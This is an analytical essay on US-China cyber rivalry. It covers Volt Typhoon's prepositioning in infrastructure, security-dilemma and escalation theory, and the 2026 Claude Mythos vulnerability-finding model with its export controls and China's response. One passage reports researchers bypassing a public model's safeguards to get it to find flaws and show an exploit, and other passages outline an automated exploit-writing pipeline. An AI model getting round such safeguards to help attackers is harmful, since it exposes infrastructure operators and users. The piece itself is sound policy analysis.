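A government that breaks into a network for one purpose may find other uses for the access. According to documents published in 2014, the NSA broke into the servers of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, partly to learn whether it worked with the Chinese military. The agency also wanted to use Huawei's equipment to spy on the company's foreign customers and, if the president ordered it, to attack them. An American official could describe the first aim as defence, but a Chinese official who found the intrusion would have had no reason to assume that defence was its only purpose.

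Buchanan therefore concludes that any intrusion into an important network is threatening, whatever its purpose. The simple attacks that erased data at Aramco and Sony needed no more access than a defensive intrusion does. A government that finds an intruder may dismiss the intrusion as contingency planning, or it may decide that an attack is close and try to strike first. *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 6* (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018), a debate about his book, includes his example of a series of break-ins at American military networks in 1998. Senior officials feared that Saddam Hussein's hackers were preparing a crippling attack, but the intruders were three teenagers and a twenty-year-old who had done it for fun.

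### What American agencies found

In May 2023 the United States and its closest intelligence partners warned about a Chinese state-sponsored group that Microsoft had named Volt Typhoon. Microsoft had only medium confidence at the time that the group was seeking the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis (Bamber and Shelley, *Major Cyber Incident*, 2026). By February 2024 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the agency that helps protect American civilian networks, had high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt infrastructure. They gave their reasons in a joint report, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024).

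Volt Typhoon had been found in the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations on the American mainland and in territories including Guam, a Pacific island with large American bases. Some networks showed signs that the hackers had kept access for at least five years, since early 2019 or before.

The hackers typically entered through a flaw in an internet-facing router, firewall or similar device. They then stole an administrator's password and worked with tools already installed on the system, a practice called "living off the land", which leaves little malicious software for a scanner to detect. In some cases they may have avoided using stolen accounts outside office hours. At one organisation they probably copied the password database from three servers over four years. In another case they reached one industrial control system and could move to a second. An intruder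 with access to such systems could shut off the cooling in a server room or interfere with energy and water controls.

The agencies decided that this was not ordinary spying because of the hackers' choice of targets and how little they did inside the networks. Once they had working passwords, they did little except explore the network and return from time to time to make sure the passwords still worked. Security companies had also seen them become inactive without taking data. Some victims were small organisations that had little worth stealing but provided services to larger ones or to important places.

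An intruder's choice of target can be strong evidence of its purpose. Suppose that 80% of intrusions are for spying and 20% are for sabotage, and that 1% of spying intrusions and 10% of sabotage intrusions target small water utilities. An intrusion discovered in a small water utility then has about a 71% chance of being for sabotage. Buchanan was right that the method of entry reveals little about purpose, but he may have underestimated how much the location reveals. American officials treated another Chinese campaign, Salt Typhoon, as more or less normal espionage because the hackers broke into telephone companies and listened to officials' calls.

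### Taiwan and the meeting in Geneva

The 2024 advisory referred to a major crisis or conflict but did not mention Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. The link to Taiwan is based partly on geography, since American forces would use Guam and the Pacific ports in a war over the island, and partly on a closed meeting in Geneva in December 2024.

The Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* reports that American officials were used to hearing Chinese officials blame Volt Typhoon on criminals. Taiwan News, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that Wang Lei, a senior Chinese cyber official, indicated in Geneva that the intrusions resulted from American military support for Taiwan. He did not say that China was responsible, and *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the *Journal* as calling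 his remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous". Most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission and a warning.

This account comes from unnamed American officials, who may have heard what they expected to hear. It is still plausible, because hidden access can deter the United States only if American leaders know about it. A vague remark in a private meeting would be a fairly easy way to tell them.

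Even a full confession would not have settled whether China is a security-seeking state or a greedy one. China regards Taiwan as its own territory and says that American support encourages the island to break away permanently. The United States sees China as threatening to seize by force a place it does not govern. A Chinese government that feared American intervention would want to be able to slow down American ports and communications, and so would one that wanted to conquer Taiwan undisturbed. The intrusions are fairly good evidence of what China wants to be able to do in a war, but poor evidence of whether it intends to start one.

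### Defend forward

In its cyber strategy of September 2018, the US Defense Department promised to "defend forward to disrupt or halt malicious cyber activity at its source", including activity well below the level of armed conflict. A month earlier, President Trump had made it easier for the military to get approval for such operations. US Cyber Command, which carries them out, called its approach "persistent engagement".

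Some of U.S. Cyber Command's foreign operations are hard to object to, such as sending teams to dozens of countries, at their governments' invitation, to look for hackers in local networks and publish what they find. Others are more aggressive. During the American elections of November 2018, Cyber Command reportedly cut off internet access at a Russian company that spread propaganda on social media. In June 2019 *The New York Times* reported that American operators had placed potentially disabling code in Russia's power grid, partly as a warning. Trump denied the story. If it was accurate, the United States was planting code in a rival's civilian infrastructure at about the time the earliest signs of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, appeared in American networks.

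Volt Typhoon was not necessarily a response to "defend forward". Chinese military writers had discussed attacking an enemy's networks long before 2018, and the conflict over Taiwan is much older than either policy. But "defend forward" made the kind of defensive intrusion Buchanan had described a public doctrine. American officials meant that they would stop attacks before they reached American networks, but a Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that they intended to be inside Chinese networks.

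### China's accusations

In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of using 42 hacking tools to break into the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's official time. Power grids, banks and telephone networks need accurate time, so the center would be a useful target for a saboteur. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on August 27, 2026* (2026), Lin described the case as prepositioning for possible "large-scale destructive operations" and complained that the United States had never responded to it.

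Other accusations mix sabotage with spying. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that the Chinese security company 360 accused North American groups of attacking Chinese energy, telecommunications, transport and timekeeping organisations in 2025. It also describes a group called NightEagle that stole one organisation's email for nearly a year and is interested in Chinese semiconductors and AI. A Chinese government centre counted more than 270,000 foreign attacks on the computer systems of the 2025 Asian Winter Games in Harbin. So many attacks were probably mostly automated attempts, which are weak evidence of any government's plans.

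The case against the NSA depends mainly on claims by Chinese agencies and the companies that work with them, which have an obvious motive to answer American accusations with their own. Even so, it would be surprising if the United States had never looked for a way into Chinese infrastructure, given the operations it prepared in Iran and reportedly carried out in Russia.

### The state of the contest in late 2026

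Neither side has backed off. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized internet domains belonging to two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. CNA's *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate* (2026) reports that a Chinese firm ran them and that, according to the department, its clients included China's civilian intelligence agency and military. The same week, Trump declared a national emergency over foreign-made equipment in the American power grid. The NSA was reportedly planning its biggest reorganisation in at least a decade, with a new unit devoted to China. In Global Times' *NSA’s reported restructuring with China-focused organization signals shift toward ‘systemic competition’* (2026), a Chinese analyst warned that American infiltration could steadily erode trust between the two countries.

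Volt Typhoon is still active. In early 2024 the FBI disrupted the KV Botnet, a network of hijacked routers that the group used to hide where its traffic came from. In October 2026 researchers at Black Lotus Labs, part of the American telecommunications company Lumen, described the network the group used afterwards, which they call Silent Train. According to Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*, it consists of short-lived chains of hijacked routers, office equipment and other devices. The hackers can assemble a new chain in under two minutes, use it for about four hours and then clean up after themselves. The researchers have notified hundreds of victims, including water, energy, rail, aviation and emergency services. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, cites unnamed sources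 who say the operation also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities.

American defenders have usually been slow to catch such networks. According to Lawfare, the KV Botnet ran for about two years before detection, and another Chinese network, Raptor Train, lasted more than four years before the United States disrupted it. Volt Typhoon had already begun to use Silent Train in late 2023, before the FBI disrupted the KV Botnet, so the operation set the group back much less than it might have.

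Better defence may even lead to more break-ins. If an intruder has a 5% chance of losing its access to a network each month, through discovery or a routine upgrade, that access has a 54% chance of lasting a year. To be 90% sure of still having access to at least one network after a year, the intruder needs to break into three. If defenders improve and the monthly risk rises to 10%, the chance of lasting a year falls to 28%, and the intruder needs to break into seven. The defenders would then find more intrusions and could easily conclude that the rival had become more aggressive. In practice the extra effort would put off some intruders, but probably not a large state that expects to need the access in a war.

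### Why nobody can count cyber weapons

The missile gap closed once satellites could photograph launch sites, but no similar method can show how much damage China could do to American networks, or the United States to Chinese ones. Code takes up no space that an inspector could measure, and a government can copy it in seconds. Kello says that states know both too much and too little, since they know that their rivals have such weapons but not how powerful the weapons are or where they are aimed. Counting the devices in Silent Train would be almost no help in judging the threat, because the number at any one moment is effectively close to zero, according to Michael Horka, the head of the Black Lotus Labs research.

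Governments also cannot show off cyber weapons as they show off missiles. A missile still works after a parade through Red Square, but a government that demonstrates how it would switch off a rival's power station shows the rival which flaw to repair or which password to change. Michael Daniel, who coordinated American cyber policy under Obama, said that a cyber capability is "very easy to defend against" once you know much about it. A state that wants to deter a rival therefore has to hint at what it can do, as Wang Lei may have done in Geneva, and the rival has to guess whether the capability exists.

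Reassuring the other side is just as difficult. If China announced that it had left every American water system, the United States could not verify the claim, because a hacker who has deleted every trace of an intrusion might still have the passwords. No inspection can prove that a government has no hidden access, whereas Khrushchev could have shown the Americans his launchers, even though that would have been dangerous.

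Buchanan suggested that states could show good intentions by giving up something useful, for example by reporting zero-day vulnerabilities to manufacturers instead of hoarding them. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its review, but a rival cannot verify that figure, and the remaining flaws may have been the valuable ones. Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours, and American analysts suspect that its hackers get early access to this information. AI models that find many vulnerabilities may make each disclosure an even weaker signal of good intentions.

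### Does attack have the advantage?

Officials in many countries believe attack is much easier than defence in cyberspace. If they are right, and if defensive intrusions look like offensive ones, the cyber competition belongs in the most dangerous of Jervis's four situations. Rebecca Slayton, a historian of technology at Cornell, thinks the belief is mistaken, or at least far too general.

In a 2017 article, she defined the balance as the value of an operation minus its cost for the attacker, compared with the same difference for the defender. It depends on who is attacking whom, with what skills and for what purpose. Causing a precise physical effect in a well-protected network costs much more than breaking into a badly run one, because the attacker has to understand complicated machinery and keep the operation secret for a long time. She estimated that Stuxnet, which is usually cited as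 proof of the attacker's advantage, very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran. She also estimated that both sides valued success at around a hundred times what they spent, so cost was unlikely to determine what either side did.

In her review of Buchanan's book, Slayton pointed out that most successful intrusions use known flaws, which the victims could have fixed. She also noted that military officials who say attack has the advantage are often asking for more money and authority for attack, and that security companies sell more when their customers are frightened. The British arms firms of 1909 had a similar interest in alarming reports, but that did not make every report false. Lumen sells security services too, but the FBI and its foreign partners had reached similar conclusions about Volt Typhoon.

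Buchanan replied that he agreed with much of this but that it made little difference to his argument, because policymakers act on what they believe, as they did in 1914, and most believe that attackers have the advantage. He is right about what causes fear. But if the belief is wrong, governments can reduce the fear by correcting the belief and repairing their networks. Repairs would not help much if attackers really could get in everywhere.

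Slayton's method gives a mixed answer for Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group. The United States has about 150,000 public water systems, many of them small and short of money, and the group can choose the weakest, so the attacker surely has the advantage in getting into one. It is much less certain that China could disrupt enough of them, when it wanted to and for long enough, to affect a war in the Pacific. Slayton also cites the political scientist Erik Gartzke's argument that disrupting networks hurts an advancing army more than a defending one, because attackers depend more on communications. In a war over Taiwan, China would be moving forces across the strait and the United States across an ocean, so it's hard to say which side this would favour.

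### Do cyber operations escalate?

Buchanan's critics mostly accepted that states have strong reasons to break into each other's networks, but they doubted that this leads to war. Jon Lindsay, a political scientist then at the University of Toronto, argued in the roundtable that states often choose hacking because they want to avoid a fight. He compared it with Cold War spying, which was intense and costly but taught each side what the other cared about. A government that discovers how badly it would do in a war might also make concessions instead of fighting. That would keep the peace, but it might leave an American ally such as Taiwan worse off.

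Lindsay also argued that hackers who attack a network risk losing the chance to spy on it, and that spying is so valuable that they will usually prefer to keep spying than attack. This seems right for a foreign ministry's email, but it hardly applies to a small water utility, where an attacker would lose little intelligence.

Nina Kollars, another reviewer, thought Buchanan paid too little attention to non-government hackers. In October 2016 an attack disrupted thousands of websites, and investigators traced the software behind it to a dispute over customers among people who sold services to players of the computer game *Minecraft*. Uncertainty about whether a government was responsible could make victims more cautious about retaliating. The firm behind QScan and QTRouter has state clients and is the kind of intermediary that creates this uncertainty. Buchanan answered that only states can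 carry out the most powerful operations.

Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett went further than Lindsay and argued that constant contact makes cyberspace stable. In their view, nuclear deterrence works by preventing any attack, which is impossible where networks are connected and rivals are always probing them. They argue that states instead compete constantly for small gains, which they call "agreed competition". States tacitly accept that nobody will cause damage equivalent to an armed attack, and they learn a little more about where that limit lies from each operation. This reasoning helped to justify persistent engagement, so it suited the people who had to carry out that policy. Harknett had been a scholar in residence at Cyber Command.

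The record so far supports the optimists. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness examined 126 pairs of rival states between 2001 and 2011 and found cyber conflict in only 20 of them, most of it minor. In a 2019 paper, Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen examined 272 known operations between rivals from 2000 to 2016 and found few attempts to do decisive damage and few responses in kind. They concluded that cyber attacks neither provoke further attacks nor deter them, which counts against both the spiral model and the case for defend forward.

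These numbers cannot rule out rare disasters. Even if none of the 272 operations had led to a military response, and each was an independent test, the true risk could still be about 1% per operation (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At that risk, a hundred such operations a year would lead to at least one military response in most years. The dataset also includes only operations that somebody discovered and made public.

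Experiments suggest a reason for the restraint. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider (2019) described attacks on the United States to American survey respondents, varying the method and the damage. Respondents were less willing to support a military response to a cyber attack than to a conventional or nuclear one, even when the effects were comparable. Ordinary citizens may not react as a president's advisers would, but Schneider found something similar in wargames played by American officials and officers. According to Lindsay's summary, the players avoided cyber operations early in a crisis because they seemed too provocative, and later because bombs seemed more effective.

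Erica and Shawn Lonergan's explanation, in a 2023 book, starts from the same facts as Buchanan's. Cyber operations take a long time to prepare, their effects are limited and unpredictable, and using them reveals secrets. They are therefore poor tools for a government that wants to escalate quickly. The Lonergans tested this against the history of US dealings with its main rivals and against several international crises. They argue that cyber operations can even calm a crisis by giving leaders an alternative to bombing. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, Trump called off an air strike, the United States reportedly attacked Iranian military computers instead, and no war followed.

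At least one partial exception occurred in May 2019, when Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers. But the two sides were already shelling each other, so the hacking did not start the violence.

### Prepositioning and the limits of the evidence

Most of these studies concern operations that did modest damage in peacetime or in limited crises. They largely leave out prepositioning, because a dormant foothold does no damage until someone uses it, and researchers who do record one may well classify it as spying. Bamber and Shelley's database lists Volt Typhoon as data theft and "hijacking with misuse", although the main worry is what the group might do later.

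The United States had warned that it might treat the hacking of civilian infrastructure as an act of war. When it discovered Volt Typhoon's Chinese hackers in such infrastructure, it published their methods, removed those it could find, dismantled one of their networks and complained in Geneva. Lindsay would have predicted roughly this response. But neither country expected to be at war within days, so the episode provides little evidence of how either would behave if it did.

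The arguments for restraint also weaken in a war over Taiwan. The tacit agreement that Fischerkeller and Harknett describe covers competition below the level of armed attack, whereas prepositioning prepares for operations above it. The Lonergans' point about limited effects would matter less to a government that only needed to delay American reinforcements by a week or two. Russia had already decided on war when it used hidden access in this way on 24 February 2022, disabling thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe about an hour before its troops invaded.

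More worryingly, prepositioning could help cause a war that neither side had decided on. Slayton noted that an intruder who waits is more likely to be found, and may lose access at any moment if the target changes its systems. In a crisis, American defenders would search their networks much harder, and Chinese commanders might see their access disappearing, which would give them a reason to use it before it was gone. American leaders who found intruders in ports and power companies just as Chinese ships were gathering would have a reason to assume that China was about to attack. Jervis asked whether it was better to strike first or to wait, and waiting looks bad when the enemy can remove the weapon at any time. Wargames about hacked nuclear command systems come closer to this situation than any of the historical data.

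Nobody knows how likely China is to attack American water supplies in a crisis over Taiwan. Chinese leaders might well hold back, because an attack would probably bring the United States into a war that they hoped to keep it out of. They might also doubt that code written years earlier would still work. The peacetime record is good evidence that ordinary hacking will not start a war between the two countries, but it would be unwise to rely on that record to predict the first days of a Taiwan crisis.

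Governments can reduce the danger without knowing an intruder's intentions. A water company that can run its pumps by hand, or a port that has rehearsed a week without its computers, loses much less if an intruder turns out to be a saboteur. As in the arming game, being able to survive a betrayal makes restraint less risky. These measures also have the rare advantage of being plainly defensive, since they give the United States no new way to attack China.

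## Claude Mythos and China's response in 2026

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them. Anthropic thought it too dangerous for public release and offered it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their systems before other companies built similar models. None of the partners it named was Chinese. By the end of June a Chinese company had announced a rival model, and in September China's minister of state security cited Mythos as a sign of growing danger to the country's infrastructure.

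### What Mythos could do

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's own tests. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The test was easier than a real attack because it left out the barrier that normally isolates a web page from the rest of the computer. In another test, on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten up-to-date targets, while Opus 4.6 took full control of none.

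Getting these results took little skill. The researchers put a program in an isolated container and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt to find a vulnerability. The model then read the code, ran the program and tested for possible flaws. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, starting with those the model had ranked as most likely to contain flaws. A final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, a thousand runs costing less than $20,000 in total uncovered a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen other findings. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for attacks in the evening and had working ones by morning.

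Claude Mythos found many flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, but after several thousand scans it could not break into a Linux machine from outside, because Linux has several layers of defence. It could take over a machine only if it already had an ordinary user's account there.

Outside tests make it hard to dismiss Claude Mythos as a marketing stunt, as the security writer Bruce Schneier did according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*. Anthropic did have a commercial reason to advertise the model's power, but the British government's AI Security Institute also called it a step up from its predecessors in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* notes, however, that the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks unaided. A month later the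 institute tested a newer version, which completed one simulated network attack in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in three of ten, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said the model had helped it find more than 270 flaws.

### Who could use it

Anthropic shared the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. The 12 founding members were all based in the United States and included Apple, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic itself. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. In its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic named China among the states whose attacks threatened infrastructure, and wrote that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". On 2 June it added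 about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

The NSA, an intelligence agency that also attacks foreign networks, was one of the early users, according to two sources quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on 19 April. It belongs to the Defense Department, which was then arguing in court that Anthropic's products endangered national security. The department had wanted to use the company's models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic had refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. CISA, the country's main civilian cyber defender, still had no access two days later, Axios reported.

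The NSA reportedly first used Mythos to scan its own systems and then to look for flaws in Microsoft software (eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*). In June the *Financial Times* reported that the agency had started to explore offensive uses and that Anthropic engineers were helping it build custom applications. *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) adds that it was unclear whether the agency had used the model in a live operation.

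### Eighteen days of export controls

The American government was also afraid of what others might do with the model. On 9 June Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5, to a few trusted partners, and Fable 5, the same model with strong safeguards, to the public. Three days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this step unprecedented. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter, which Reuters obtained, cited possible use by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

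Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify some software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and that recalling a product on such grounds would stop nearly all new releases. It later tested other models and found that many weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If those tests were sound, the order denied Chinese intelligence something it could already get at home. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and officials may have worried about what else Fable 5 would do if its safeguards were bypassed the same way.

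On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The government lifted all the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, an advance look at its threat reports, and staff and computing power for joint research. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

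The controls lasted less than three weeks, but Chinese readers had good reason to remember them. The US government had shown that it could decide by letter who could use a private company's model, and after the dispute the company worked more closely with the government than before.

### Zhou Hongyi's "cyber nuclear weapon"

On 24 June, while the export order was still in force, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, formerly Qihoo 360, spoke at a conference in Beijing. Zhou Hongyi called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and said that American organisations could use it to search China for weaknesses, while Chinese defenders were not even allowed a glimpse of it. He wanted a Chinese equivalent that would deter attacks much as nuclear states deter one another, reports Shen (2026), in *Mutually assured disruption?*

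Zhou then presented 360's new system, Tulongfeng. The company said that the system had found 3,432 software flaws, of which the Chinese government had confirmed 105, or about 3%, according to TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”* (2026). Many of the unconfirmed flaws may have been awaiting review, but nobody outside China has been able to check them. A companion system, Yitianzhen, automates defence. Zhou said that Chinese models were still 20 to 30% behind in basic ability, and that 360 made up for this by coordinating many specialised programs.

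Earlier evidence suggests that 360 had a working system, though one less capable than Mythos. In April, Gu (2026) wrote on the Chinese news site Huanqiu that the system had found nearly 1,000 flaws, and that state databases and manufacturers had confirmed more than 50 serious ones in products including Windows, Office and Android. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* describes an examination of these claims by Eugenio Benincasa, a researcher at ETH Zurich. According to OODA Loop's article of the same title, experts cautioned that the system seemed to speed up separate stages of the research, whereas Mythos could go from a one-paragraph request to a finished attack. Nobody has published a test of Tulongfeng like the British institute's test of Mythos.

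360 also restricted its tool. In July, the Gartner analysts Chen, Zhao and Yu (2026) noted in *第一时间解读:360公司推出针对Claude Mythos的回应性产品* that it was open only to an elite group of domestic partners. Other companies in China therefore had access to neither Claude Mythos nor 360's tool.

### Beijing's alarm

*China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reports that by August officials in Beijing were privately worried that the United States could turn Mythos into an offensive weapon. In public, China was promoting AI as a cheap, open technology that every country should share.

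On 13 September, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published a signed article in the journal of the country's internet regulator. Chen listed six dangers from AI. The second was a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber attack and defence, and he gave Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples. He wrote that such models made it much faster to find flaws and turn them into weapons, which put critical Chinese infrastructure at serious risk (Stan (2026), in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*). Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, points out that Chen did not claim that anyone had used either model against China.

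This omission makes the warning more believable. Chen's ministry had accused the NSA the year before of breaking into China's national time service, so it would probably have mentioned an attack with Mythos if it had known of one. Chen seems to have been describing a capability that worried him. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had also warned that advanced AI could reshape cyber attack and defence within months rather than years.

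A few Californian programmers announced that, with AI's help, they had written a worm, or self-spreading program, capable of hijacking millions of accounts on WeChat, the app much of China uses for messages and payments. Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) describes how such episodes turned Beijing's attention from deepfakes and child safety to national security in the days before Xi Jinping was due to meet Donald Trump.

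### Why a repair tool looks like a weapon

Repairing a software flaw and exploiting it both require finding it first. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Mythos's ability to attack software came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from training by Anthropic specifically for that purpose. The same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws.

Defense and offense also overlap because defenders often need a working attack to know which flaws matter. In FreeBSD, another operating system, Mythos found a 17-year-old mistake that looked harmless because the system had a standard protection against that kind of error. The researchers did not see that the protection did not cover this code, and that a stranger on the internet could take over the server, until the model wrote an attack. A defender who uses Mythos thoroughly will therefore accumulate working attacks, even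 with no intention of using them against anyone.

A country cannot protect its software by keeping the source code secret, because Mythos could reconstruct an approximation of that code from a finished commercial program and search it for flaws. An American agency would not need a Chinese company's cooperation to examine its products.

Zhou's nuclear comparison is misleading in one way. A warhead does not protect the country it is aimed at, but when Microsoft or the Linux developers fix a flaw that Mythos found, every user who installs the update is safer, including those in China. American use of Mythos has probably closed many ways into Chinese networks. It helps much less with software that only China uses, whose makers were not Glasswing partners. A government that finds a flaw can also keep it secret, so a Chinese official who heard that the NSA was searching Microsoft's products could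 not tell which of the flaws it found would be fixed.

### When more searching helps the defender

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, examines how the balance between attack and defence changes when both sides invest more. In its simple models of both ground invasions and attacks through software flaws, growing investment favours the attacker while investment is low, and the defender once it is high.

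With software, this is because an attacker needs a flaw the defender has missed. Suppose a program has ten flaws, each side has the same probability p of finding any one of them, and the defender repairs whatever it finds. The chance that the attacker finds a particular flaw and the defender misses it is p(1 − p). The chance that this happens with at least one of the ten is 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))¹⁰.

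| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker has a way in |
|---|---|
| 5% | 39% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 80% | 83% |
| 95% | 39% |
| 99% | 9% |

When hardly anyone searches for software flaws, attackers rarely find any. Moderate searching helps attackers because the two sides find different flaws, but if both sides search almost exhaustively, very little is left for attackers to find. AI that searches cheaply and continuously should move both sides toward exhaustive searching. Anthropic also expected a dangerous transition followed by a lasting advantage for defenders. It cited the example of fuzzers, programs that bombard software with random input until it crashes. People once feared that fuzzers would mainly help attackers, but they became a standard tool of defence.

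Project Glasswing was an attempt to avoid the dangerous cases in the middle of the table by giving defenders a head start. If defenders find 95% of the flaws while attackers still find 20%, the attackers' chance of finding a way in falls from 83% to about 10%. When the attackers also reach 95%, that chance rises to 39%, unless the defenders have improved again.

From China's perspective, the same head start is a threat. If a Chinese company can find only 20% of the flaws in its own software and an American agency can find 95%, the chance that the agency finds no way in is less than one in a million. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why Zhou said that China could not wait until its models had caught up.

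Attackers and defenders who use similar models will tend to find the same flaws, so their searches are not independent. This overlap makes it more valuable for defenders to search first, because they can then fix the flaws that attackers would have found. Searching first helps only if defenders make those repairs.

### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

Fixing flaws has been slower than finding them. When Anthropic announced Mythos, developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found. By June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones, and Anthropic said the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and fixing them. In the example above, if a defender finds 99% of the flaws but repairs only half of those, an equally capable attacker has a way in 99.9% of the time, which is worse than any row of the table.

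Publishing a software update can also help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. From a list of 100 known Linux flaws, Mythos picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote successful attacks for more than half of those. One of the more difficult attacks took less than a day and cost under $2,000, whereas a skilled researcher would traditionally have needed days or weeks. If half of the machines still running the old version installed the update every 30 days, 72% of machines would still be exposed when an attack that took two weeks to write was ready, compared with 98% for an attack that took one day.

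After six months at that rate, fewer than 2% of machines would still be exposed, so a six-month lead could be very valuable for systems that people keep up to date. In practice, much of that time passes before the update exists. Anthropic gives developers up to 135 days before it publishes the details of a flaw. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's safeguards, were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skills. By that estimate, models about as capable as the original Mythos Preview should have become freely available in October or November 2026. A developer who used all 135 days would have left users only two or three months to install the update.

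Some systems never get an update. A water company may run pumps with software whose maker has gone out of business, or with a controller that it cannot stop for an update. Such systems stay exposed until somebody replaces them or disconnects them from the network. The Chinese hackers of Volt Typhoon have sought out this kind of equipment in the United States, and China must have plenty of it too. Anthropic has since given the tools to more defenders. On 21 August, its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also announced a $35 million fund for open-source software. Money and better models will help less with equipment that nobody can update.

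By mid-September, reports of new vulnerabilities had reached record levels, but Martin found that nobody had yet observed a matching rise in cyberattacks. The simplest explanation is that defenders had the best tools first, as Anthropic intended. But the September figures predate the point at which open-weight models were expected to catch up, and they exclude undetected intrusions, which can go unnoticed for years, as Volt Typhoon's did. The figures are good evidence against an immediate surge in AI-driven crime, but much weaker evidence about what governments are doing.

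Rushing to patch flaws can also cause outages. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. According to the Associated Press, the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures. The director of national intelligence, though, blamed the NSA's outage on the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. If a similar outage happened during a crisis with China, officials could easily mistake a faulty patch for the start of an attack.

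### Fear, business and politics

Zhou's company had promoted this idea for years. He said in 2018 that whoever mastered automated flaw-finding would have the advantage in cyber attack and defence, according to *AI vulnerability scanning*, and 360 had its own system running before Mythos was widely known. Other Chinese firms were working on similar tools, and two days after Anthropic's announcement, Tencent's *Discovering 33 zero-day vulnerabilities* (2026) advertised the results of one. Tulongfeng was therefore only partly a response to Mythos. Mythos gave Zhou a frightening American rival to compare his product with, much as Krupp's new workshops had given British arms firms a reason to ask for orders in 1909.

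Chen had political reasons for his warning. The first danger he named was that hostile forces would use AI to spread rumours and threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, which concerns the regime's safety more than the country's. He also used the article to attack American export controls and closed AI systems, and he did not mention China's own hacking. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, told AFP that China worried that "security" would become a pretext for holding back its technology. A minister who shared that worry would want to present America's closed models as the real danger.

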